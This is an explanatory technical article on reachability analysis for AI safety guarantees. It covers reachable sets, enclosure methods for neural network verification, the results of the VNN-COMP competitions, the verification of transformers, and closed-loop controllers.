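# Bounding the states an AI system can be driven into by faults or adversaries

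## What is a reachable set, and why does a safety guarantee depend on it?

Reachability analysis is a branch of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets its specification. It aims to compute every state a system can reach from given starting states and check whether any of them must never occur. Computer scientists began to automate such proofs for digital systems in the early 1980s. Researchers extended the method in the 1990s to systems whose state changes continuously, such as vehicles, and now also apply it to neural networks and the machines they control.

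The reachable set matters to AI safety because many formal guarantees have the form "property P holds in every state the system can reach". P might be "the car is on the road" or "the network does not command a climb". Such a guarantee is only as good as the bound on those states.

### States, disturbances and the reachable set

A *state* is everything about a system at one moment that affects what it does next, such as the position, heading and speed of a car, or the values inside a network. An *input* is whatever the system receives from outside, such as a steering command, a camera image or a line of text. A *disturbance* is an outside effect that nobody steering the system chose, such as a gust of wind, a slipping tyre or sensor noise. Any analysis has to assume a limit on disturbances, because a strong enough gust can put an aircraft almost anywhere. The limits are stated as a list of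 what can go wrong, or what an adversary can change, and by how much. Engineers call this list a *fault model* when it covers broken parts and a *threat model* when it covers a deliberate attacker.

Once those limits are fixed, the reachable set has an exact definition. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, take a rule for how the state x changes under a disturbance w, a set X₀ of initial states and a set W of allowed disturbances. The *reachable set* at time t is then

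Reach_t(X₀) = { ξ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, and w(s) ∈ W for every s from 0 to t }

where ξ(t; x₀, w) is the state at time t of a system that started at x₀ and met the disturbances w on the way. Joining these sets over all times up to T gives everything reachable within a *horizon* of length T. For a neural network on its own, with no machine attached, the definition shrinks to the set of outputs f(x) over all allowed inputs x, which is how Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define it.

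The *unsafe set* contains the states or outputs that must never occur. A system is safe over a time horizon if its reachable set shares no state with the unsafe set at any time in that horizon. *Backward* reachability starts from the unsafe set and finds the states from which some allowed disturbance could drive the system into it.

### Enclosures and inner approximations

Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for most systems of interest. For many classes of system, no algorithm can decide whether a given state is reachable. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite a proof of this even for systems with three or more variables that only move at a constant velocity within each region of space. Analysts therefore approximate the reachable set, and it matters a great deal whether they overestimate or underestimate it.

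An *enclosure* (also called an "over-approximation") contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If the enclosure does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set, so the system is proven safe. If the enclosure does overlap the unsafe set, the result is ambiguous. The system may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the overlap may contain only states it cannot reach, which would make the alarm false. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give an example from an automated insulin pump. For one setting of the control algorithm, the patient's blood glucose stayed below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours throughout the computed enclosure. For another setting, the enclosure rose above that limit, so the analysis could not prove that glucose would stay below it, though it also did not show that a patient would exceed it. False alarms are a problem in practice too. *Robust Verification of Controllers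 under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes approximation errors large enough to stop existing tools from certifying safety.

An *inner approximation* contains only reachable states but may miss some. The states observed in testing are one example. If any of them is unsafe, the system is unsafe, but even if all of them are safe, the system may still be able to reach an unsafe state that the tests missed. Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 simulations of a small system with four modes of operation, starting from random points, and only 6 entered one particular mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to find a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

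A verification method is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case as true or false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Methods built on enclosures are typically sound but incomplete, while methods that compute the exact set can be both sound and complete. The usual reason for giving up completeness is computation time. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes that verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem. Using an enclosure makes it feasible to verify larger networks.

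### A worked example

Take a system whose state is a single number x. At each step the number halves and a disturbance adds to it:

x' = x/2 + w

where x' is the next state. The system starts at 0, the disturbance satisfies |w| ≤ 0.2, and the unsafe set is x ≥ 0.5. The state climbs fastest when w takes its largest value every time, so the largest reachable values are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3875. After k steps the formula is 0.4 × (1 − 1/2ᵏ), which approaches 0.4 and never gets there. The system therefore never reaches 0.5, however long it runs.

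A shorter argument gives the same conclusion. If x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, half of it lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and adding w cannot take the result outside −0.4 to 0.4. A system that starts in this interval never leaves it, which makes the interval an *invariant set*. The interval is also an enclosure, slightly larger than the reachable set, and one line of arithmetic shows that it bounds the state over an unlimited horizon.

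A looser enclosure could have caused a false alarm. A tool that adds a safety margin of 0.1 at every step would compute upper bounds of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. After three steps it could no longer rule out x ≥ 0.5, although no allowed disturbance takes the real system past 0.4.

Now suppose that the bound on the disturbance was wrong and w can be as large as 0.3. The largest values are again 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, but this time the system can reach them, so the proof fails at step 3, even though its original arithmetic was correct. In this system the largest value approaches twice the bound on w, so the conclusion holds only if the true bound is at most 0.25.

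Testing could easily miss the problem. If w is drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.3 at each step, only about one run in ten thousand has x ≥ 0.5 at step 3. A set of a thousand three-step test runs would show nothing wrong about nine times in ten.

### The two parts of a guarantee

Most formal guarantees have the same two parts as this example. The first is a proof that P holds throughout some set S; here, that no number between −0.4 and 0.4 is unsafe. The second is a containment claim, that the system stays in S. Together they imply that P holds in every state the system can reach. If the containment claim is false, the system can reach states outside S, and the proof, though still correct for S, does not cover them.

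A system can lose its safety proof without having an accident. If the true disturbance bound in the example is 0.22, the stated bound is false and the system can leave the interval, but it never passes 0.44. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes this point for learning systems: a model that fails to cover the true behaviour can still keep the system safe if it errs towards overestimating danger. But someone then has to show separately that the model errs in that direction.

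*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in *closed loop*, meaning a network together with the system it steers, where each output affects the next input. It certifies the system over an operating domain, which is assumed to include the region where the system is expected to remain. The reachability computation must then determine which states in that domain actually occur. *GUARDIAN* (2026) instead proves containment for systems whose perception is under attack. The proof is by induction, like the one for the interval above. If the state is in the safe set now, a filter on the controls keeps it there at the next step. The proof assumes, among other things, that one safe direction of control works for every state the system might currently be in.

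The dependence on assumptions can itself be written as a formula. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put it as

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The letters have new meanings in this formula. If a model m and its design data x satisfy the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumptions A hold for the whole arrangement u of model, data, real system and surroundings, then the real system w in its environment e satisfies the guarantee G. Without A, the abstract result establishes nothing about the real system. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned the model. Only 6% concerned the set of states within which the claims hold, and assumptions about faults and tampering were rarer still. The survey excluded security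 research, so it probably understates how often engineers write such assumptions down.

### Where the bound on disturbances comes from

The worked example used the number 0.2 without saying where it came from. In real analyses, such a number often comes from measurement. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) assumes known limits on how large a disturbance is and how fast it changes, and notes that in practice these can be computed from simulation or test data. This is reasonable engineering, but the largest disturbance in a test record is an inner approximation of what can happen. A proof that relies on it doesn't cover larger disturbances that the tests missed, which is the weakness of testing that the proof was meant to overcome.

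*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes between two guarantees that a robot arm stays in its safe set. The guarantee is absolute if the disturbance limit is known in advance. If the limit comes from data, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate the user picks, and only if recent and future data are statistically interchangeable.

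A safety proof about a model carries over to the real system if the model's reachable set contains the real system's, a relation called *reachset conformance*. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues aim for this in models of a car's brake system by widening the models' uncertainty until their reachable sets cover the measured behaviour. In practice, such methods require containment only for a finite collection of test cases. As a result, according to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), engineers can check conformance on the samples they have but cannot prove it in general.

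Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, compared two car-racing controllers over 540 simulated runs each. The controller that ignored disturbances crashed 141 times. The one that computed an enclosure of the states the car could reach under each candidate manoeuvre crashed 26 times, and in 25 of those cases the car had started so close to the edge of the track that the controller never found a safe manoeuvre. But the researchers had given this controller valid limits on the disturbances they injected, so the results don't show how well it would perform with incorrect limits. They acknowledge that if real disturbances are larger, or act on the car differently from the model, the controller's list of safe manoeuvres is no longer accurate.

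A bound on a disturbance covers how it enters the system as well as its size. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies this kind of guarantee to a language model. Its result requires that the disturbance have a known limit and enter only through the channel the controller itself uses to act.

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because its software relied on a wrong bound. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4. An analysis had found seven variables that might grow too large when the computer converted them to integers. Engineers protected four and left three unprotected, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin kept those values small. The new rocket built up much more horizontal speed early in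 its flight, one of the unprotected values overflowed, and both guidance units shut down. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody had checked the variable's assumed range against that trajectory. The engineers relied on an informal argument, but a formal proof that omitted the trajectory would have had the same gap.

### What drives a system out of bounds, and what counts as evidence

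Three kinds of cause can put a system into a state that its designers did not expect.

- Disturbances and ordinary inputs: the gust, the noisy sensor, the unusual but legitimate request.
- Faults in stored weights or hardware, such as a *bit flip*, the change of one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or back. A fault of this kind can change the rule by which the system moves, so the reachable set has to cover the damaged versions of the system too.
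- An adversary's choices, among them the *adversarial input*, which somebody has selected to make the system fail.

A worst-case enclosure holds whether a disturbance comes from a fault or an adversary, as long as the disturbance is within the stated limits. The cause matters a great deal in testing, though. In the one-dimensional example, random disturbances of up to 0.3 reach the unsafe set at step 3 in about one in ten thousand runs, but an adversary who controls the disturbance can choose 0.3 at all three steps and reach it on the first attempt.

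The evidence about reachable states also comes in three kinds. Proof, usually by an enclosure, covers every trajectory that the model and its stated limits allow. Search, which engineers call *falsification* when they use it to find a failure, looks for one trajectory that ends in the unsafe set, often by repeatedly adjusting a simulation to bring it closer to that set. Finding such a trajectory shows that the unsafe set is reachable, but a failed search leaves the question open. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) reviews such methods for systems too complex for formal verification, along with methods that estimate the probability of failure. Sampling draws states at random and uses them to infer how much of the reachable set an estimate has captured. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability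 Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) contrasts the absolute coverage of model-based proofs with the probabilistic statements that samples support. Those statements assume that new states come from the same distribution as the sample.

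## How do tools enclose every output a neural network can produce?

The reachable set of a neural network on its own is the set of its possible outputs, which the network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. In a *ReLU network* (short for "rectified linear unit") that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. One layer therefore computes

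h = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the layer's input, W holds the weights and b the constants. The part inside the brackets is easy to handle. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the bend in ReLU at 0.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the methods differ:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Whatever the sign of x, one neuron outputs its size and the other outputs 0. So y is the absolute value of x, and the exact reachable set is [0, 1]. A tool has to arrive at this from the weights and the input range alone, and most tools do so one layer at a time. They describe the set of values entering a layer by some simple shape, then compute a shape for the values leaving it. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the condition that makes this sound:

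f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a))

In *abstract interpretation*, a tool computes a shape for each layer that contains every output the layer can produce from points in the previous shape. In symbols, f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)), where a describes the previous shape, γ(a) is the set of points in it, f is the layer and f# is the tool's version of the layer. If every layer meets this condition, the last shape contains everything the network can output from inputs in the first shape.

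### Intervals

The simplest shape is a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so each neuron's output lies in [0, 1], and the sum lies in [0, 2]. This interval is sound, but twice as wide as the true range.

For y to be 2, both neurons would have to output 1 at once, but the first does so only when x = 1 and the second only when x = −1. Once the tool reduces the neurons to two separate ranges, it no longer tracks that both depend on the same x, so it has to allow every combination of values, including impossible ones. Real layers have hundreds of neurons that depend on the same inputs, and intervals lose all those links at every layer.

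Interval bounds take little more time to compute than running the network. They work much better on some networks than on others that compute nearly the same function. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical results that extend the universal approximation theorem to interval analysis. In principle, a network whose interval bounds are too wide to be useful can be replaced by a close approximation with narrow bounds, but the construction is likely to be exponential in the size of the input domain. It is more practical to train the network from the start so that its interval bounds stay narrow.

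### Zonotopes and star sets

A *zonotope* keeps the link between neurons by writing every quantity as a formula in shared unknowns. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as the set of points

Aν + a, with each entry of ν between −1 and 1

where a is the centre and the matrix A fixes how far each unknown in ν moves each coordinate. Two neurons that share an unknown move together. Multiplying by weights and adding constants causes no loss, because the tool can apply W to both A and a and add b to the centre.

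ReLU causes no loss either if the neuron is *stable*, meaning that its input cannot change sign within the computed range. It then passes everything on or outputs 0 throughout. For an unstable neuron, whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the tool encloses the bent line in a slanted band and adds a new unknown for the position within the band. The usual band has slope u/(u − l), which is 1/2 in the example:

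ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + ε₁/4

ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4

with ε₁ and ε₂ between −1 and 1. In the sum, the x terms cancel and leave 1/2 + (ε₁ + ε₂)/4. This lies between 0 and 1, so the zonotope gives the exact range.

Zonotopes sometimes give looser bounds than intervals. For example, the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has the true range [−1, 1], which intervals give exactly. The zonotope gives x + (ε₁ − ε₂)/4, with the range [−1.5, 1.5], because the slanted band contains negative values that ReLU can never output. The zonotope also gains a new unknown for every unstable neuron. According to the textbook, tools can cap the number of unknowns, which saves time but reduces precision.

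A *star set* is a zonotope with linear constraints on its unknowns. For the first neuron, a tool can replace the band by the triangle

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ (x + 1)/2

which is the tightest convex shape around the bent line. (A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) With one triangle per neuron, the star set gives the exact range for both the sum and the difference. The price is that the tool has to solve an optimisation problem, a linear program, for each bound it wants.

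### Linear relaxation

The CROWN family of methods bounds the output directly between two linear functions of the input. For each unstable neuron it needs one straight line above ReLU and one below. The upper lines in the example are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

and they add up to exactly 1, so y ≤ 1.

The lower lines can be chosen more freely. Any line through 0 with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, so ReLU(x) ≥ αx and ReLU(−x) ≥ −βx for any α and β in that range. Together these give y ≥ (α − β)x, which is sound for every choice of slopes but much tighter for some than for others. If the two slopes are equal, the bound is 0, which is exact. With α = 1 and β = 0, the bound is only y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1.

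The tool α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, therefore searches for good slopes. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it improves the bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train networks. In a deep network, the method works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with a line in terms of the previous layer until the bound depends only on the input. To bound a quantity from above, it uses the upper line for neurons that raise the quantity and the lower line for neurons that lower it. The method scales in large part because these steps are mostly matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors.

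### Splitting into cases

Some true properties can't be proved by any of the methods described so far. Suppose the unsafe set is "both neurons output at least 0.4". No input causes this, because for every input at least one of them outputs 0. But the outputs can be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and any convex set that contains both points also contains (0.5, 0.5), which is unsafe. Intervals, zonotopes, triangles and pairs of lines all describe convex sets, so each raises a false alarm here, whatever slopes the tool chooses.

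Cutting the input range at 0 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0. For x between −1 and 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. Both neurons are stable on each half, so even intervals are exact. The same cut gives [0, 1] for the original sum.

*Branch and bound* automates this. The tool computes a quick enclosure and stops if the enclosure doesn't overlap the unsafe set. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each half until it has cleared every case or found an input that violates the property. It can split the problem by dividing the range of an input or by fixing the sign of one neuron's input. Dividing input ranges works well for networks with few inputs. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, does this on small problems and splits on neurons in larger ReLU networks. With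 n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, more than a billion for n = 30, so the method needs bounds tight enough to rule out most combinations without checking each one. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for incorporating the signs already fixed into the linear bounds.

Two older fields offer other ways to organise the cases. *Mixed-integer programming* gives each unstable neuron a switch d that must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron in the example, the constraints are

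h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ d, h ≤ x + 1 − d

The constraints force h = x when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. If the solver lets d take fractional values, they reduce to the triangle from the star set, so the solver starts from that relaxation and then branches by fixing individual d values to 0 or 1.

*SMT solvers* (satisfiability modulo theories) treat each neuron's sign as a true-or-false statement and look for a consistent assignment. When a partial assignment fails, the solver records why. In the example, having both neurons on requires both x > 0 and x < 0, so after one failure the solver can skip every later case that includes that pair. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, works this way.

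Leaving rounding errors and programming bugs aside, these methods are both sound and complete for ReLU networks. They may just take too long.

### How hard the problem is

Reachability for ReLU networks, the problem of deciding whether any allowed input can produce an output in a given set, is NP-complete. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) credits this result to Guy Katz and colleagues, who published it in 2017 along with Reluplex, an early SMT solver for such networks. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed input, but every known algorithm that always finds such an input, or proves that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case.

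*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that illustrates the reason. Edoardo Manino built it by translating logical formulas into networks, with one input for each true-or-false variable. Half of each network evaluates the formula to produce the first output. The other half makes the second output positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that only true-or-false inputs count. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and keeps the second at or below 0. A verifier that was always fast and correct could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution, which nobody knows how to do.

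Manino's networks have a single hidden layer, so a network doesn't have to be deep for the problem to be hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that a basic verification task is hard even for two-layer networks with one output.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) shows that for shallow networks, and for a design called a two-level lattice, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else stays fixed, including the number of inputs. Each neuron of a shallow network switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, and a tool needs one case for each region between the boundaries. With two inputs, 64 boundaries are lines that divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. With 64 or more inputs, they can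 create 2⁶⁴ regions, about 18 billion billion. So the number of inputs that can vary matters at least as much as the size of the network.

Given these results, nobody should expect a complete tool to finish on every large network, so tools run with a time limit and may return "unknown". The results do not show that any particular large network is hard to verify.

### What the tools can prove

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost and scale the results so that the best tool on each set of problems scores 100.

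Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. That year had 16 regular problem sets, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. The July 2026 edition had 13 ranked tools, 24 regular sets and 6 extended ones. The results for the regular sets were as follows.

| Tool | Main method | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2025 correct (of 2,699) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | 2026 correct (of 3,373) |
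|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | combination of most methods above | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
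| Bright | linear relaxation, branch and bound | – | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes | – | – | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | linear relaxation without splitting | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| ACT | branch and bound | – | – | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | star sets | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |
| Agate | intervals, branch and bound | – | – | 0 | 254 |

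Unlike the other tools, SobolBox infers "proved" from sampled outputs, and its developer describes those answers as unsound. The other scores also reflect wrong answers and invalid counterexamples, which is why Agate scored 0.

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is largely the work of the coding agent Claude Code. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the agent to produce it in two months. Vibecheck scored within 3% of the winner, ahead of tools that research groups have developed for years. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the regular sets.

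In 2026, the winner correctly answered 94% of the regular problems and all 245 of the extended ones. But about a third of the regular problems concern two small text classifiers with roughly 4,000 parameters each, and the winner solved all of those. Counterexamples also count as correct answers, and 1,982 of the winner's 3,164 correct answers were proofs. The following table shows how its results varied with the kind of network.

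| Networks (2026) | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Correct answers by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
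| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, none of them proofs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every problem for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but just over 60% for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. The VGG-16 problems are probably easier than the network's size suggests, because some allow only a single pixel to change. The lattice networks have only two inputs, a case where Ferlez and Shoukry's result implies manageable growth. Of the 209 regular problems that the winner did not answer correctly, 190 come from five sets of image classifiers, where thousands of pixels can vary at once.

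Tools have improved substantially on small networks. ACAS Xu, for example, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on which turns to make to avoid a collision. The original verification runs took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 problems under a time limit of 116 seconds.

Most of the improvement on these networks seems to come from splitting. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered as a deliberately basic comparison, looks for a counterexample and then applies optimised linear bounds once, without case splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. On a set of malware classifiers it proved 120 of 121, so splitting was hardly needed there. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100, but that comparison is unfair because the proposers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

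Image classifiers still take a lot of computing time to verify, even when developers train them to be easy to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, using 10,000 test images for each and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The property to prove was that no small change to the pixels would make the network mislabel the image. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. The worst case was a wide network tested with pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. The network classified 85% of the unaltered images correctly, the tool proved the property for 60%, and 14% remained undecided.

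Properties of this kind are also local, so a proof covers only the images within a small distance of one chosen image. The problem set *cersyve* is an exception because its properties must hold everywhere in the bounded state space of a control system. The winner settled all 12 problems in that set, for networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

### Transformers

Modern language models are transformers, and their layers contain operations that are harder to enclose than ReLU. In the attention step, a transformer computes weights for different parts of its input and takes a weighted average. A function called *softmax* makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Intervals lose the fact that the weights add up to 1, just as they lost the link between ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Suppose softmax computes two weights from two scores whose difference ranges from −1 to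 1. Each weight then lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. Their true sum is always 1, but adding the intervals gives anything from 0.54 to 1.46, and the error carries over into the average. Attention is also harder to enclose because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, whereas the weights in an ordinary layer are fixed.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) handles softmax by rewriting it in terms of differences between scores and keeping the shared unknowns throughout, so that comparisons between weights still reflect their common source. The method is proven sound, and a check against 200,000 samples per configuration found no violations. The paper presents it as the first sound treatment of softmax for whole sets, which seems overstated because PyRAT and α,β-CROWN already bounded networks containing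 softmax.

The vision transformers at VNN-COMP show how far general-purpose tools have got. Their designers limited them to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler component. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255, and a tool has 100 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026, so it made no visible progress on this set. These rates probably understate how often a tool would succeed on a random image, because the designers left out the easiest ones.

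ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 as proved in 2026. This result is hard to interpret because the designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a tool would lose no points here for wrongly answering "proved". The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers on other sets.

One way to handle language is to leave the transformer out of the proof, as is done for the two small text classifiers mentioned above. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers shorten to 30 numbers. They draw a box around the numbers for many rewordings of one sentence, and the tool checks that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. In 2026 the winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Nobody has enclosed the language model that produces the numbers, so a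 rewording that the designers didn't think of may fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box also may not correspond to any sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports output bounds for complete language transformers much larger than the models in earlier work. That work applied polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes by allowing products of the unknowns, to custom-built classifiers with at most ten blocks and far fewer than a million parameters. Its developers considered models the size of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, intractable. The new method takes 0.7 seconds per input on BERT-tiny, a miniature version that labels film reviews as positive or negative. On the full GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, it takes about 18 seconds per input on a single processor core to bound the scores of all 50,257 possible next tokens.

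The researchers also ran α-CROWN on BERT-tiny for comparison. The tool could not process the standard forms of two operations, so they substituted others, and the altered model classified 90% of the evaluation examples correctly, compared with 100% for the original. The resulting bounds hold only for the altered model. The GPT-2 computation needed no such change, but each run covers a small neighbourhood of one input and a single prediction step. The running time also does not show how large that neighbourhood can be before the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

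## What happens to the enclosure when the network acts again and again?

A network in closed loop runs at every control step, so a tool has to enclose the combined behavior of the network and the machine over the whole time horizon. Fink, Adiego and colleagues note in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that methods for a single pass through a network generally can't do this by themselves.

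The standard method starts from an enclosure X̂₀ of the initial states and repeats three operations at every control step:

1. Enclose every command the network can give for a state in the current set.
2. Push the states, the commands and the allowed disturbances through the equations of motion to get an enclosure of the next states.
3. Compare the result with the unsafe set, then use it as the current set for the next step.

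If f gives the next state, u is the network and W is the set of allowed disturbances, each new enclosure has to satisfy

X̂ₖ₊₁ ⊇ { f(x, u(x), w) : x ∈ X̂ₖ, w ∈ W }

The method is sound by induction. If X̂ₖ contains every state the system can reach in k steps, then X̂ₖ₊₁ contains every state it can reach in k + 1. But the method also carries any unreachable states in X̂ₖ into the next step's calculation, so the excess can grow.

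### How the excess accumulates

One reason the enclosure can grow too wide is that the tool doesn't track how the command depends on the state. Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller's command is u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u, so the state halves at every step. If x starts in [−1, 1], a tool that stores only separate ranges for x and u computes [−0.5, 0.5] for u and [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed range is about ±58.

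Another cause is the shape of the enclosure. For example, a system might start with two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and rotate them by 45° around the origin at every step. After one step, the reachable set is a square standing on one corner, which extends to √2 along each axis. A tool that can only store boxes with sides parallel to the axes needs a box with that half-width, which doubles the area. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that the system cannot reach, and the half-width grows to 2. After eight steps, the system has made a full turn and the reachable set is the original square again, but the tool's box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

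Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*. Shorter steps make it worse here, because the tool draws a new box more often. With 360 steps of 1°, the box would be about 480 times as wide after one turn. The effect can also make a stable system look unstable. If every 45° step also shrinks all distances by 20%, then after a full turn the true set is 17% of its original width, while the box is 2.7 times its original width.

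A zonotope can store the tilted square exactly, which removes the wrapping effect in this example, but not in general. Networks and non-linear equations of motion bend the set at every step, so the tool has to add a margin. It also has to simplify the shape regularly to keep the description from growing too long.

### Ways to slow the growth

*Symbolic* analysis treats several steps as one formula and draws a box only at the end. In the rotation example, eight steps together amount to no change, so the box is exact. However, the problem to solve is larger, because a formula for ten steps contains ten copies of the network and of the equations of motion. Akinwande and colleagues compromise by using symbolic runs of up to ten steps and drawing boxes between the runs.

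*Set splitting* divides the initial states the way branch and bound divides input ranges. Networks and equations of motion are closer to straight lines over a small piece, so the margins shrink. But each added variable multiplies the number of pieces. Cutting every range in half gives 16 pieces for four variables and 4,096 for twelve.

A *Taylor model* describes each state variable as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that covers the error. The polynomial can follow curved sets and preserves the links between variables, so only the error interval is subject to wrapping. However, a Taylor polynomial matches a function around one point, and here it must be accurate across a whole set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* illustrates the problem with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. A Taylor enclosure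 of degree 10 is about 30 million times wider than the true range, and raising the degree makes it worse. Chebyshev polynomials are fitted to the whole interval, and an enclosure of the same degree that uses them is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The problem is most severe for steep switching functions, where the controller changes from one decision to another. If the equations contain only polynomials, the two methods give identical results.

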